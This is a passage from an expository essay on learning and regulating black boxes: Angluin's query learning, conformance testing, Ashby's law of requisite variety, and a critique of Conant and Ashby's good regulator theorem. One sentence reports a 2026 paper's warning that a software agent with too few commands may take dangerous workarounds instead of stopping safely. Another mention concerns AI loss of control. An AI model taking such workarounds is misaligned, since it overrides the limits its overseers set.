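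| Presses so far | Lamp now | Lamp after one more press |
|---|---|---|
| none | lit | dark |
| one | dark | dark |
| two | dark | lit |
| three | lit | dark |

One press and two presses give the same results in every column but the last, so the learner now treats them as different states. Three presses give the same results as no presses, so it treats those as the same state. The new machine has three states in a ring, and this time the reply is yes.

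Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, reports that the time her algorithm needs grows only as a polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. The same paper shows that this speed depends on the counterexamples. Suppose that a device accepts exactly one string of *n* binary digits, like a password. If the replies to equivalence queries are only yes or no, a learner may need 2ⁿ – 1 queries, which is more than a million for a password of twenty digits. If the replies include counterexamples, the learner can find the password with one query by proposing a machine that never accepts anything, because the only possible counterexample is the password itself.

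So the learner avoids exponentially many tests only because someone who already knows the answer helps. Angluin also described a "majority vote" strategy, in which the learner always proposes whatever more than half of the remaining candidates agree on. Each counterexample eliminates at least half of them, so about twenty queries are enough for a million candidates. This strategy also needs a teacher who can answer the queries. *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026) points out that a black-box implementation often comes without one.

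Even the membership queries require an assumption that Ashby did not make. Each query begins from the same starting state, so the learner must be able to reset the box, which is easy with most software but impossible with a patient.

### Testing without a teacher

In practice, engineers replace the teacher with *conformance testing*. They derive a set of input sequences from the proposed machine and run them on the box. If the box ever responds differently from the machine, they have a counterexample. If every response matches, they accept the machine.

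Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, make the same point as Moore's second theorem. No finite set of tests can catch every faulty box, because a box may behave correctly for as long as the longest test and go wrong at the next input. Testers therefore have to say which faults they are looking for. They call the set of machines that the box might be a *fault domain*, and a set of tests is complete for that domain if every machine in it that passes is equivalent to the proposed one.

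The traditional fault domain contains all machines with at most a certain number of states. In the W-method, which Vasilevskii and Chow devised independently, the tester first takes the box to each state of the proposed machine, then tries every sequence of inputs up to a certain length, and finally enters inputs that would tell the states apart. The middle step takes the most work. With ten inputs, each extra state the tester allows for multiplies the number of longest sequences by ten, so six extra states multiply it by a million. Vaandrager and Melse doubt that a small number of extra states is a realistic assumption, because one additional true-or-false variable in a program can double the number of states.

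Vaandrager and Melse propose a different assumption, that any extra states lie close to familiar ones. One of their examples is a turnstile that stays locked until somebody inserts a coin, and then lets one person push through. The tester reaches the locked state by doing nothing and the unlocked state by inserting one coin. The new fault domain contains every machine whose states all lie within *k* further inputs of the states reached in these two ways. With two possible inputs, coin and push, such a machine can have up to 5 states if *k* is 1 and up to 3,071 if *k* is 10. Vaandrager and Melse proved that some standard testing methods already cover this much larger domain, although their inventors designed them for a small number of extra states.

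This is an improvement, since many programming errors are probably of this kind, but the new domain leaves out Fields's clock. A turnstile that stops requiring coins after the hundredth one has states about a hundred inputs away from the start, and a tester who chose *k* = 10 has no guarantee of finding them. The domain can also leave out some small machines, as noted in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026), which extends the W-method to wider classes of automata.

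Prior knowledge can sharply reduce the amount of testing needed. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026) studies systems in which an error is final, so that every later input also produces an error. Its small example is a simplified version of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, with four possible messages. One set of seven tests contains 18 messages. Stopping each test at the first error reduces this to 11. If the tester also has a correct and complete list of the sequences that lead to errors, only one test of two messages remains. On larger benchmarks, such strong knowledge made learning faster by orders of magnitude. If the list is wrong, the shortened tests may miss the sequence that matters, so Kruger and colleagues combine them with longer tests when they are not sure the list is correct.

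Engineers have learned useful machines in this way. Chalupar and colleagues built a Lego robot to press the keys of a card reader for internet banking, and the four-state machine they obtained revealed a security flaw. *Applying Automata Learning to Embedded Control Software* reports a far larger case, a controller with 77 inputs and 3,410 states. Learning it took about 60 million queries, or roughly 230 for each pair of state and input. Proposing machines was easy, but none of the existing testing methods that the researchers tried could find counterexamples to some of the wrong ones, so they had to develop a better method. They confirmed the final result by looking inside the box, building a second model directly from the controller's code and showing that the two were equivalent.

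Without that last step, the only guarantee is that the learned machine agrees with the box on every sequence tried, as *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* states. Ashby would have recognised this as a re-coding of the record. Any stronger guarantee depends on the fault domain.

### What a run of clean tests is worth

A tester who cannot justify a fault domain may still be able to put an upper limit on how often the box fails. Suppose the box fails on a fraction ε of all cases and the tester draws *N* cases at random. The chance of no failures is (1 – ε)^*N*, which equals 0.05 when ε is close to 3/*N*. So after 1,000 trials without a failure, the tester can put the failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This means that if the rate were 0.3% or more, 1,000 trials would all pass at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below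 0.3%. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

Angluin used the same reasoning to do without a teacher who says whether a proposed machine is correct. The learner instead checks the machine against randomly drawn cases and accepts it if it passes them all. Each proposal is another chance to accept a bad machine, so later proposals have to pass more checks. For an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, the first proposal has to pass 369 checks, and each later one about 70 more than the one before. The accepted machine is probably approximately correct, a standard that Leslie Valiant had introduced in 1984.

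This guarantee requires no limit on the number of states, and it avoids Moore's theorem by establishing less. A tester who tries 3,000 random combinations on the six-digit lock and never opens it can conclude that fewer than about one combination in a thousand works. That is correct, since only one in a million does. The result is useful if the people using the lock also press digits at random, but it doesn't apply to a thief who has seen the combination and can open the lock every time.

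The tester's figure therefore holds only for cases drawn in the same way as the tests. Angluin accordingly defines error under the same probability distribution that supplies the examples. The figure also counts all failures equally, though a rate of 0.3% might be excellent for a vending machine and intolerable for a mine. And the trials have to be independent, which is doubtful for a box with memory unless the tester can reset it completely. If the box is the impostor lamp that behaves properly for a million readings, and nobody resets its counter, it will pass the first two thousand trials.

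## How much a regulator must be able to do: the law of requisite variety

Someone with a complete and correct table for a black box may still be unable to regulate it because they have too few ways of acting on it. Ashby turned this observation into a theorem, the law of requisite variety, in chapter 11 of his 1956 book. Variety is his measure of the number of distinct states or responses. The law gives a lower bound on the variety of outcomes under the best possible regulation.

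Before stating the law, Ashby described regulation as a way of keeping information out. Suppose a buyer tests two water-baths for a day against similar disturbances. With the better bath, the buyer can't tell from the temperature record when somebody put in a cold flask. Likewise, people in a room with a good air-conditioner and drawn blinds can't tell what the weather is like outside.

### A game played on a table

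Ashby derived the law from a game between two players, D (the disturbance) and R (the regulator). D picks a row of a table, R sees the choice and picks a column, and the letter where the row and column meet is the outcome.

| Disturbance | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *b* | *a* | *c* |
| 2 | *a* | *c* | *b* |
| 3 | *c* | *b* | *a* |

R can get *a* every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R can also get *b* every time, or *c*. If a third person names a target before each round, R can produce any sequence that person asks for, whatever D does. Ashby concluded that perfect regulation makes complete control possible.

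Without column γ, R can still get *a* against disturbances 1 and 2, but disturbance 3 leads to *b* or *c*. However well R plays, at least two different outcomes will occur.

The law depends on no outcome appearing twice in the same column, which is true of this table. If R always gives the same response, different disturbances therefore lead to different outcomes. With two responses, R can send at most two disturbances to the same outcome, so ten disturbances must produce at least five outcomes. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

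R cannot always reach this minimum. Ashby printed a table with nine disturbances and three responses, for which the formula gives a minimum of three outcomes. R cannot get below five with that table, partly because the fourth disturbance leads to *b* whatever R does, and no other disturbance can lead to *b*.

If V stands for variety measured as a logarithm, and Z for the outcomes, division becomes subtraction:

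V(Z) ≥ V(D) – V(R).

Ten disturbances have a variety of 3.32 bits and two responses have a variety of 1 bit. The difference is 2.32 bits, the base-2 logarithm of five. Ashby summarized this by saying that "variety can destroy variety".

### The law in terms of information

Counting disturbances gives a daily one the same weight as a very rare one. Ashby therefore proved a second version of the law using Shannon's entropy, which accounts for how often each disturbance occurs. H(R|D) is the uncertainty that remains about the response once the disturbance is known. The proof has four steps.

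1. H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R), because each side is the entropy of the disturbance and the response taken together.
2. The condition on the columns becomes H(Z|R) ≥ H(D|R). For a given response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance.
3. So H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(Z|R). The right-hand side is the entropy of the response and the outcome together, which is at most H(R) + H(Z).
4. Subtracting H(R) gives H(Z) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) – H(R).

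If the disturbance completely determines the response, H(R|D) is zero and the result has the same form as the counting version. But if a fair coin toss determines which of two responses R makes, H(R) and H(R|D) are both 1 bit and cancel out, so having two responses doesn't make the outcome more constant. Regulation therefore depends on H(R) – H(R|D), the *mutual information* between response and disturbance, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

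A regulator therefore needs enough responses and must know which one suits each disturbance. Heylighen points out in *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* that a blind action is less likely to be right when there are more possible disturbances. He regards the law of requisite knowledge as equivalent to the good regulator theorem of 1970. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes a system's intrinsic variety, which is what it can do, from its effective variety, which is what it will do, and applies Ashby's law to effective variety. For example, a heating system powerful enough for a blizzard will still leave the room cold if its thermostat is broken.

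Ashby also connected the law to Shannon's work on communication. A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry reliably in a given time. Shannon had proved that a correction channel can remove no more noise from a message than the amount of information it can carry. Ashby treated the disturbance as the noise, the regulator as the correction channel, and a constant outcome as the message. A regulator's ability to regulate therefore cannot exceed its capacity as a channel.

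A regulator can be limited by what it can sense or by what it can do. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general gets intelligence from ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the ten million needed for complete regulation. Better intelligence would not be enough either, because the general can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day.

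### When one response covers many disturbances

The calculation about the general assumes that every enemy manoeuvre needs its own answer. But a strong enough wall might stop thousands of different manoeuvres. Ashby gave a table in which the simple form of the law fails for this reason. Here it is with its columns rearranged.

| Disturbance | α | β | γ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | *d* | *b* | *a* |
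| 2 | *a* | *d* | *a* | *d* |
| 3 | *a* | *a* | *d* | *a* |
| 4 | *a* | *b* | *d* | *b* |
| 5 | *b* | *a* | *d* | *d* |

R can get *a* every time with only two responses, by playing α against the first four disturbances and β against the fifth. Dividing five disturbances by two responses would wrongly suggest that at least three outcomes must occur. If D never plays 5, R can play α every time without looking at D's move.

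Ashby corrected the law for such cases. If an outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, each response can send up to *k* disturbances to the same outcome, so

V(Z) ≥ V(D) – V(R) – log *k*.

In this table *k* is 4, and the corrected law allows a single outcome. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica, calls this extra reduction buffering. A tortoise's shell is a buffer because it protects against many different bites and blows in the same way. By contrast, a fencer without armour has to watch the opponent and parry each thrust differently.

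This weakens the link between regulating a black box and knowing about it. Someone who can put a buffer between the box and whatever needs protection may not have to find out which disturbance has occurred. But they do have to know that the buffer works against every disturbance that might occur, and a record of past disturbances may not show that.

### Sensing the cause and sensing the error

So far R has seen D's move before responding, which a thermostat cannot do. *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes* (Conant, 1969) analyses the difference between error-controlled regulators, such as the thermostat, and cause-controlled regulators, which sense the disturbance itself.

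The cow in Conant and Ashby's example has both kinds of control. Besides the nerves in its skin, it has a brain centre that responds to falling blood temperature but usually acts only as a reserve. Conant and Ashby cited the 1969 paper for the claim that error control can never reduce the entropy of the outcomes to zero.

Ashby had already reached an even stronger conclusion for his table game. Suppose no outcome appears twice in a column, and R must now choose its response according to the outcome. If the outcome is *a*, R's rule gives a particular response, say β. But *a* appears at most once in column β, so only one disturbance can have produced it. The same is true of every other outcome, so there are as many outcomes as disturbances, and R has achieved no regulation. Ashby also argued informally that the more constant R keeps the outcome, the less R can learn from it about the disturbance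 it is supposed to counter.

Thermostats nevertheless work. Ashby's explanation was that errors come in degrees, so a small error can give the regulator the information it needs to prevent a large one. For example, an animal passes through many stages of dehydration before it dies of thirst, and a slight thirst can make it drink in time.

Conant's abstract adds that error-controlled regulators work by exploiting constraints in the sequence of disturbances. A draught that has cooled a room for one minute will probably keep cooling it for the next, so a regulator that detects the error too late to prevent the first minute's cooling can still use it to help counter the second's.

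Now suppose that successive disturbances are unrelated. Each minute, something pushes a room's temperature up or down by one degree, with equal probability. Without a thermostat, the temperature's entropy after 100 minutes is about 4.4 bits. A thermostat that cancels each push one minute late keeps the entropy at 1 bit. It can't do better, because the temperature has already changed by the time it detects a push. A regulator with advance warning of each push could reduce the entropy to zero.

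Conant and Ashby's claim holds for this room because new, unpredictable disturbances keep arriving, but it doesn't hold for every error-controlled device in the long run. For example, a controller that responds to the accumulated error (integral control) can eventually eliminate the error caused by a constant disturbance.

### How much a measurement can add

The corrected version of Ashby's law combines what a regulator achieves by responding differently to different disturbances with what it achieves by using one response for many of them. Touchette and Lloyd separated these two contributions in a more general setting, first in a shorter paper, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), and then in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004).

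They compared two ways of acting on a system whose present state is uncertain. An open-loop controller acts without measuring the state, while a closed-loop controller measures it first. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a post that explains the result, calls them "blind" and "sighted". If X is the system's initial state and C is the state of the controller, then

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open, max) + I(X;C).

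The left-hand side is how much the sighted controller reduces the system's entropy. The first term on the right is the largest reduction any blind action could achieve from any starting distribution. The last term is the mutual information between state and controller, which is the information the controller gains by measuring the state.

The simplest example is a system that starts in state 0 or 1 with equal probability. The controller can either leave the state alone or flip it. A controller that cannot observe the state cannot reduce the uncertainty, because both states remain equally likely whatever it does. A controller that can observe the state flips it only if it is 1, so the result is always 0. It gains 1 bit of information and removes 1 bit of entropy. If its sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it gains only 0.53 bits of information and removes only 0.53 bits of entropy.

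A sensor that is always wrong also carries 1 bit. The controller then flips every 0 and leaves every 1, so the final state is always 1. Its entropy is zero, but the result is always wrong if the goal is 0. The bound, like Conant and Ashby's measure of success, concerns how constant the final state is, not which state it is. *Goal directed optimisation requires information* considers the case where the controller has a particular goal.

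The proof treats a sighted controller, once it has its reading, as a blind controller facing a narrower range of possible states. The measurement reduces the average uncertainty about the state by I(X;C), and the action can then reduce it by at most the blind maximum. Someone who doesn't know the reading is, on average, at least as uncertain about the final state as the controller, so ignoring the reading cannot make the total reduction larger.

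One bit of information lets a controller remove at most one bit more entropy than blind control can, provided that blind control may start from any distribution. Short statements of the result sometimes omit this condition. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be in any of four positions. Lever A sends positions 1 and 2 to position 1, and leaves 3 and 4 alone. Lever B sends 3 and 4 to position 1, and moves 1 to 3 and 2 to 4. Pulling either lever blindly reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. A controller that first learns whether the position is in the lower or upper pair can choose the right lever and always end at position 1. With one bit of information, it removes 1.5 bits more than blind control did. The theorem still holds, because pulling lever A blindly would remove a full bit if the machine started in position 1 or 2 with equal probability.

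A controller can also waste information. Touchette and Lloyd considered a controller that measures how far a quantity is from its target and subtracts the measured amount. If the measurement noise is as large as the original variation, the controller gains half a bit of information but doesn't reduce the variation, because it replaces it with an equal amount of noise. If it uses the same sensor but subtracts only half the measured amount, it removes half a bit of entropy, the most that the bound allows.

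The information in this theorem is about the system's state when the controller acts. Someone who reads a lamp and then flips a switch needs to know what the switch does to the lamp, but not how the two are wired. Ashby's experimenter could learn that from the outside. The bound takes the effects of the available actions as given, so it does not measure how difficult they are to learn.

### Very large systems

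Ashby devoted his thirteenth chapter to regulating systems much larger than the regulator. He argued that the main difficulty is usually the variety of the disturbances, not the size of the system. Large systems tend to face a greater variety of disturbances, partly because more of their parts are open to outside influences.

They also have more parts whose present state the regulator may not know, and Ashby counted this uncertainty as part of the disturbance. A railway signalman can see that it is foggy but may not know where the trains are. A black box with a hidden state poses a similar problem, so ignorance of the box adds to the variety its regulator must handle.

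If a regulator's capacity is fixed, the law limits what it can achieve, and reorganising it cannot raise that limit. The sensible aim is to get close to the maximum. An economist may have to decide which aspects of an economy to control, and a psychotherapist which symptoms to neglect. Ashby compared this limit to the statistician Ronald Fisher's finding that there is a maximum amount of information anyone can extract from a set of data.

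When a regulator has too little variety, one can accept a wider range of outcomes or increase the regulator's capacity. Ashby was more interested in finding *constraints*, which are relationships among disturbances that make their real variety smaller than it first appears. He thought this was the only hope when neither of the other options was possible. For example, suppose an official must respond to water shortages in ten districts. If each district can run short independently, there are 1,024 possible combinations. If all ten depend on the same river and always run short together, there are only two, a shortage everywhere or nowhere, and the official needs only two plans.

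Repetition is another constraint. Ashby imagined a water-bath that meets one of three disturbances at a time: a draught, sunshine or a cold object. Over a year it might meet 400 of them in any order. There are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, a number with 191 digits, and full regulation needs a different sequence of responses for each. A machine with three rules, one for each disturbance, can produce all these response sequences. Its responses over the year have as much variety as the disturbances, so it satisfies the law, but its designer has to get only three rules right.

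Someone regulating a large black box may therefore need to learn far less than the number of possible histories suggests. But this depends on the disturbances continuing to come from the same small set, and on the right response to each staying the same. Ashby thought that disturbances which occur only once were uncommon, and gave the example of an observatory preparing for a supernova. The director can't learn from repeated attempts and has to work out in advance what might happen and which equipment would suit each case.

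### A truism or a useful bound?

Ashby himself called the law "trite in the simple cases". For example, a press photographer whose twenty subjects each need a different exposure and focus needs a camera with at least twenty settings. Dewhurst (1991) went further in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calling the law "a limited tautology". He argued that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it, and may miss options when they design controllers.

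Ashby would have accepted part of this. He wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment" and compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square while three cannot. The law is still useful. If each manoeuvre needs a separate response, the general in his exercise can learn from simple arithmetic that no reorganisation of the signallers will give complete regulation.

Whether a real situation meets that condition is an empirical question, and Dewhurst's warning is sound here. A town threatened by floods of many different heights might install more gates and hire more people to operate them. It might also build a higher wall, an option that someone who thinks only about matching variety with variety could overlook. The corrected law accounts for the wall through *k*, but a planner has to estimate *k* in advance. If the planner calculates *k* afterwards from how well the wall performed,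 the formula will fit any result and predict nothing.

Ashby took too little account of this when he applied the law to dictatorship. He wrote that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", although he added that the claim needed testing. The figure doesn't follow from the law alone. One person can take in and send out only a limited amount of information, but a single decree can cover many situations, and subordinates can handle others without asking for instructions.

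*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has similar difficulties in applying the law to software agents, which are programs built around language models that use tools to carry out long tasks. Wang, Yang and colleagues propose that an agent can complete tasks robustly only if its possible outputs and its internal states each have at least as much variety as its environment. Their examples of agents that fall short include a coding agent that can only edit text, and so cannot manage a build system, and an agent that can click and type but not drag and drop. They also warn that an agent with too few commands may resort to dangerous workarounds instead of stopping safely.

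This is a sensible checklist, especially the point that an agent needs to distinguish situations as well as have enough actions for them. But the requirement is too strong if it covers every difference in the environment. A computer's memory can be in far more states than an agent will ever need to distinguish, and most of the differences don't matter for a task such as renaming a file. Ashby's simple law applies only to disturbances that would lead to different outcomes if the response stayed the same.

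Wang and colleagues also do not measure variety in any of their examples, and a count might not reveal the problem. The law can show that a regulator has too few responses, but a regulator with enough of them may still lack the right one. An agent that can click on a million points has far more responses than one that can click on ten, but neither can drag a file. Wang and colleagues come close to this point when they observe that a small set of tools an agent can combine freely may be worth more than a large set it uses rigidly.

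## The good regulator theorem: statement, proof and what it leaves unproved

A regulator with enough responses can still use the wrong ones. The law of requisite variety limits how well any regulator can do, but it does not determine how the best regulator matches its actions to what the system is doing. Conant and Ashby addressed this question in 1970. Their theorem is correct and its proof takes about a page, but it is much weaker than the claim in their paper's title.

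### The statement

The theorem concerns a system that can be in any of several states, each with a fixed probability. The regulator has a list of possible actions, and a table, ψ, gives the outcome of every action in every state. Only the regulator's policy can be chosen. It specifies how likely the regulator is to take each action in each state. The policy determines how often each outcome occurs, and therefore the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z).

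A regulator is optimal if no other policy gives a lower H(Z). The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping, *h*, from the system's states to the regulator's actions. When the system is in state *s*, this regulator always takes the action *h*(*s*). Conant and Ashby described its actions less formally as "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping".

"Simplest" has a narrow meaning here. Conant and Ashby considered a policy simplest "in an obvious sense" if all its probabilities are ones and zeros. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, expresses the same condition as minimising H(R|S), the remaining uncertainty about the action once the state is known, which is zero for any deterministic policy.

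### The proof

Most of the proof establishes a lemma, which states that if an optimal regulator might take several different actions in the same state, they all lead to the same outcome.

Suppose this were false. Then in some state, an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome *z*₁ and sometimes one that leads to *z*₂. If the regulator takes one of these actions slightly more often and the other slightly less often, a little probability moves from one outcome to the other and nothing else changes.

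Entropy always falls when two probabilities move further apart while their sum stays the same. For example, a hunter who hits nine birds in ten has a lower outcome entropy than one who hits half. So the regulator can lower H(Z) by favouring whichever of *z*₁ and *z*₂ is already more common overall, or either one if they are equally common. But an optimal regulator already has the lowest achievable H(Z), so the supposition was wrong.

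The rest of the proof removes any remaining randomness from the policy. By the lemma, if the regulator chooses among several actions in some state, they all lead to the same outcome, so it can always take the same one. Doing this for every state leaves H(Z) unchanged and makes the policy a function of the state.

To keep the proof short, Conant and Ashby also assumed that all optimal policies produce the same distribution of outcomes. This is not always true, but the proof doesn't need it, because both steps deal with one policy at a time.

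### Three states and three actions

Suppose the system has three equally likely states, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and the regulator has three actions with the same numbers. The outcome is (*r* + *s*) mod 3, which is the sum of the action *r* and the state *s*, minus 3 if that sum is 3 or more.

| State | Action 0 | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

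A regulator that always takes action 0 gets each outcome a third of the time, so H(Z) is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. Choosing actions at random does no better. But a regulator that takes action 0 in state 0, action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in state 2 always gets outcome 0, so H(Z) is zero.

To illustrate the lemma, suppose the regulator does this in states 0 and 1, but in state 2 tosses a fair coin between actions 1 and 2. It gets outcome 0 five times in six and outcome 1 otherwise, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. If it takes action 1 three-quarters of the time in state 2, the entropy falls to 0.41 bits. If it takes action 1 only a quarter of the time, the entropy rises to 0.81 bits. The entropy is lowest when it always takes action 1 in state 2.

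Two other policies are just as good, because one always gives outcome 1 and the other always gives outcome 2. In all three, the regulator takes a different action in each state, so an observer could work out the system's state from the regulator's action alone. The title of the 1970 paper describes this table well, but it becomes less accurate after small changes to the table.

### Whether every good regulator is a model

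If we add a fourth action with the same results as action 0, the regulator can choose between the two at random in state 0 and still get outcome 0 every time. The outcome's entropy is zero, so this regulator is optimal. But its action is no longer a function of the state, so it is not a model of the system, even in the weak sense that Conant and Ashby adopted.

In their first comment on the theorem, Conant and Ashby accepted that some optimal regulators are not models, but added that these are "all unnecessarily complex". Their paper's title leaves out this qualification. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* therefore concludes that the 1970 paper doesn't quite show what its title claims, even in its own terms, and notes that John Baez (2016) and John Wentworth (2021) had already pointed this out in blog posts. In Thobani's version, any system that has a good regulator has at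 least one whose actions are a function of the system's state.

The objection is correct but minor, since the coin in this example affects nothing that anyone cares about. Conant and Ashby could have kept the word "every" by changing their claim slightly. By their lemma, every optimal regulator makes the *outcome* a function of the state. If no two actions have the same result in the same state, as in the original table, then an optimal regulator can take only one action in each state, so every optimal regulator of such a system is a function of the system's state.

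The phrase "unnecessarily complex" is harder to defend. Thobani points out that a regulator without noise may take more work to design than one with some. For example, an archer whose hand shakes slightly may still hit a large target every time, and would have to train for months to remove a tremor that makes no difference to the result. The measure also counts only randomness as complexity. A regulator that looks up its action in a list of a million different entries is rated as simple as one that always does the same thing, because neither chooses its actions at random.

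### A constant action counts as a model

If action 0 in the table instead led to outcome 0 in every state, an optimal regulator could always take action 0 and ignore the system. This regulator would still count as a model of the system, because its action is a constant function of the system's state.

Thobani uses a golf example to illustrate the problem. The state is the location of the hole, and the regulator's action is the angle of the putter, which can be between 60 and 120 degrees. The ground slopes so that the ball always ends up in the hole. A golfer who fixes the putter at 63 degrees is an optimal regulator, and the angle is a constant function of the hole's location. But nobody could learn anything about the hole from the putter's angle, and Thobani sees no interesting sense in which one models the other.

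The best defence of the definition is that a model should include only what matters for its purpose. A subway map leaves out the hills, and if nothing about the hole matters to the golfer, then the right model of it is blank. This is reasonable, but it makes a blank sheet a model of everything, so learning that a regulator "is a model" may tell us nothing about it. Thobani wants a model to make predictions about the system that an agent can use, which the constant putter does not do.

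How much a regulator's actions must reveal about the system depends on the table. Suppose that no action leads to the same outcome in two different states. This is the condition that Ashby used for the law of requisite variety, with the system's state in place of the disturbance. The entropy version of that law then gives

I(R;S) ≥ H(S) – H(Z),

where I(R;S) is the mutual information between the regulator's action and the system's state. In the original table of three states, H(S) is 1.585 bits. A regulator that wants to bring H(Z) down to zero therefore needs actions that carry all 1.585 bits about the state. In the golf example the condition fails, and the regulator needs no information at all.

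So when a good regulator does have to track its system, the reason is the 1956 law, not the 1970 theorem. The law also covers imperfect regulators. In the original table, a regulator needs at least 0.94 bits of information about the state to reach an entropy of 0.65 bits. (The one that tossed a coin in state 2 had 1.13 bits.) The theorem applies only to regulators that reach the exact minimum entropy, so it implies nothing about one that errs once in a thousand times.

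### Constant outcomes and good outcomes

Entropy doesn't depend on which outcomes are wanted, so a hunter who misses every bird is an optimal regulator by Conant and Ashby's criterion. A short note titled *good regulator theorem* (2021) makes the same point with an agent that can close its eyes. If doing so always leads to the same final state, keeping them closed forever is an optimal policy. *The Algorithmic Regulator* also lists the reward for trivially predictable outcomes among the theorem's limitations, and cites Baez's complaint that the theorem's definitions of "model" and "goodness" are loose.

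In these examples a good regulator at least ties with a bad one, but the entropy criterion can also rank the bad one higher. Suppose a train always arrives late when it snows and on time on public holidays, when the line is empty. On ordinary days, the driver can choose to arrive on time or late. Over one winter, 40% of days are ordinary, 40% are snowy and 20% are holidays.

| Driver's policy on ordinary days | Days on time | Days late | Entropy |
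|---|---|---|---|
| arrive on time | 60% | 40% | 0.97 bits |
| arrive late | 20% | 80% | 0.72 bits |

The optimal driver, in Conant and Ashby's sense, arrives late whenever possible.

If holidays were more common than snow, the optimal driver would be punctual instead. This fits Conant and Ashby's last comment, that if the state probabilities drift over time, the mapping will change with them and the regulator will need "a time-varying model". In this example, however, the best action on an ordinary day changes even though ordinary days do not. It depends on how often it snows on other days, because entropy depends on the whole distribution of outcomes.

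Conant and Ashby did introduce the set of good outcomes, G, before setting it aside, and they stated clearly which definition of success they were using. Thobani reports a reviewer's suggestion that they may have thought the hard part of regulation was keeping outcomes within a narrow range, and that where the range should lie was a matter of choice. That view is correct for the original table, where a regulator that can hold the outcome at 2 can also hold it at 0, but not for the train.

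The theorem also holds under a better definition of success, in which each outcome has a score and the goal is the highest average score. A regulator with access to the state can achieve this by taking a highest-scoring action in each state and breaking ties by any fixed rule, so its action is again a function of the state. The lemma fails, because an optimal regulator can now mix different outcomes with equal scores, but the proof no longer uses it.

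This repair answers the objection about bad outcomes, but it makes the theorem look even more modest, because it reduces it to the familiar observation that someone who already knows the situation gains nothing by tossing a coin. The original version is slightly less obvious only because it uses entropy, so the choice in one state depends on what happens in the others, as in the train example.

### A regulator that already sees the state

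The policy in the theorem has a separate entry for each state of the system, which assumes that the regulator can respond differently to any two states. Conant and Ashby did not present this as an assumption. In their third comment, they described the proof's omission of the regulator's inputs almost as an advantage, because the proof then applies both to regulators that sense the disturbance and to those that sense its effects.

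The lemma depends on this assumption. Its proof changes what the regulator does in one state and keeps its behavior in the others fixed, which is impossible for a regulator that can't tell the states apart. If the regulator in the original table confuses states 1 and 2, its best policy gives both the same action, and the lowest entropy it can achieve is 0.92 bits. It would do better if it could tell them apart, but someone who looked only at the mapping might think the difference between them didn't matter.

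With a noisy sensor, even the conclusion of the theorem can be false. Suppose the sensor shows the right state nine times in ten and otherwise shows one of the other two at random. The regulator can do no better than act as if the reading were correct, which gives an entropy of 0.57 bits. But when the system is in state 1, the regulator will sometimes read 0 or 2 and take a different action, so the best regulator's action is not a function of the system's state. Later repairs of the theorem deal with regulators that see only part of what they regulate.

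The discouraging argument about black boxes, that nobody can regulate one well without a model of it, relies on the theorem. An observer outside a sealed box usually can't see its state, a difficulty to which Ashby devoted a chapter in 1956, but the 1970 theorem assumes that the regulator can. The theorem alone therefore doesn't support any conclusion about regulators that have to work from an incomplete view.

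The theorem also doesn't establish what goes on inside the regulator or how it came to act as it does. The optimal policy for the original table is a list of three entries that could be printed on a card. Someone who has the card and knows that the outcome is always 0 can fill in three of the table's nine cells, but can't work out what any other action would have done.

The card can also be produced without knowing the whole table. A learner who can see the state and the outcome could try actions in each state until outcome 0 appeared, which would take at most nine trials. The 2021 note explains this difference in terms of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. A policy lists what to do in each state, while a model predicts which state will follow from any given action. "Model-free" methods learn a policy without learning to make such predictions.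 Conant and Ashby meant only a policy by "model", so a model-free program has a model by their definition. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a brief post on results of this kind, also concludes that they don't conflict with model-free learning, because the regulator only has to get the outcomes right.

Conant and Ashby allowed for this in their discussion. They wrote that a successful regulator implies a model, whether somebody built it explicitly or it "simply developed as the regulator was improved", which is consistent with their definition. But they also offered the theorem as reassurance to a designer who begins work on airport traffic by modelling the flows around the airport. The designer may now proceed without the "nagging fear" that somebody will judge the work useless. This designer's model predicts what the traffic will do. It may well be useful, but the theorem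 doesn't show that it is necessary, because the finished regulator has to contain only the equivalent of the card.

### From "isomorphic" to "a function"

According to the abstract of the 1970 paper, a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated". An isomorphism must be one-to-one, but the proof shows only that the regulator's action is a function of the system's state, and such a function may send many states to the same action. Conant and Ashby called this function a type of isomorphism, although they had just used an equation of essentially the same form for a homomorphism between two black boxes.

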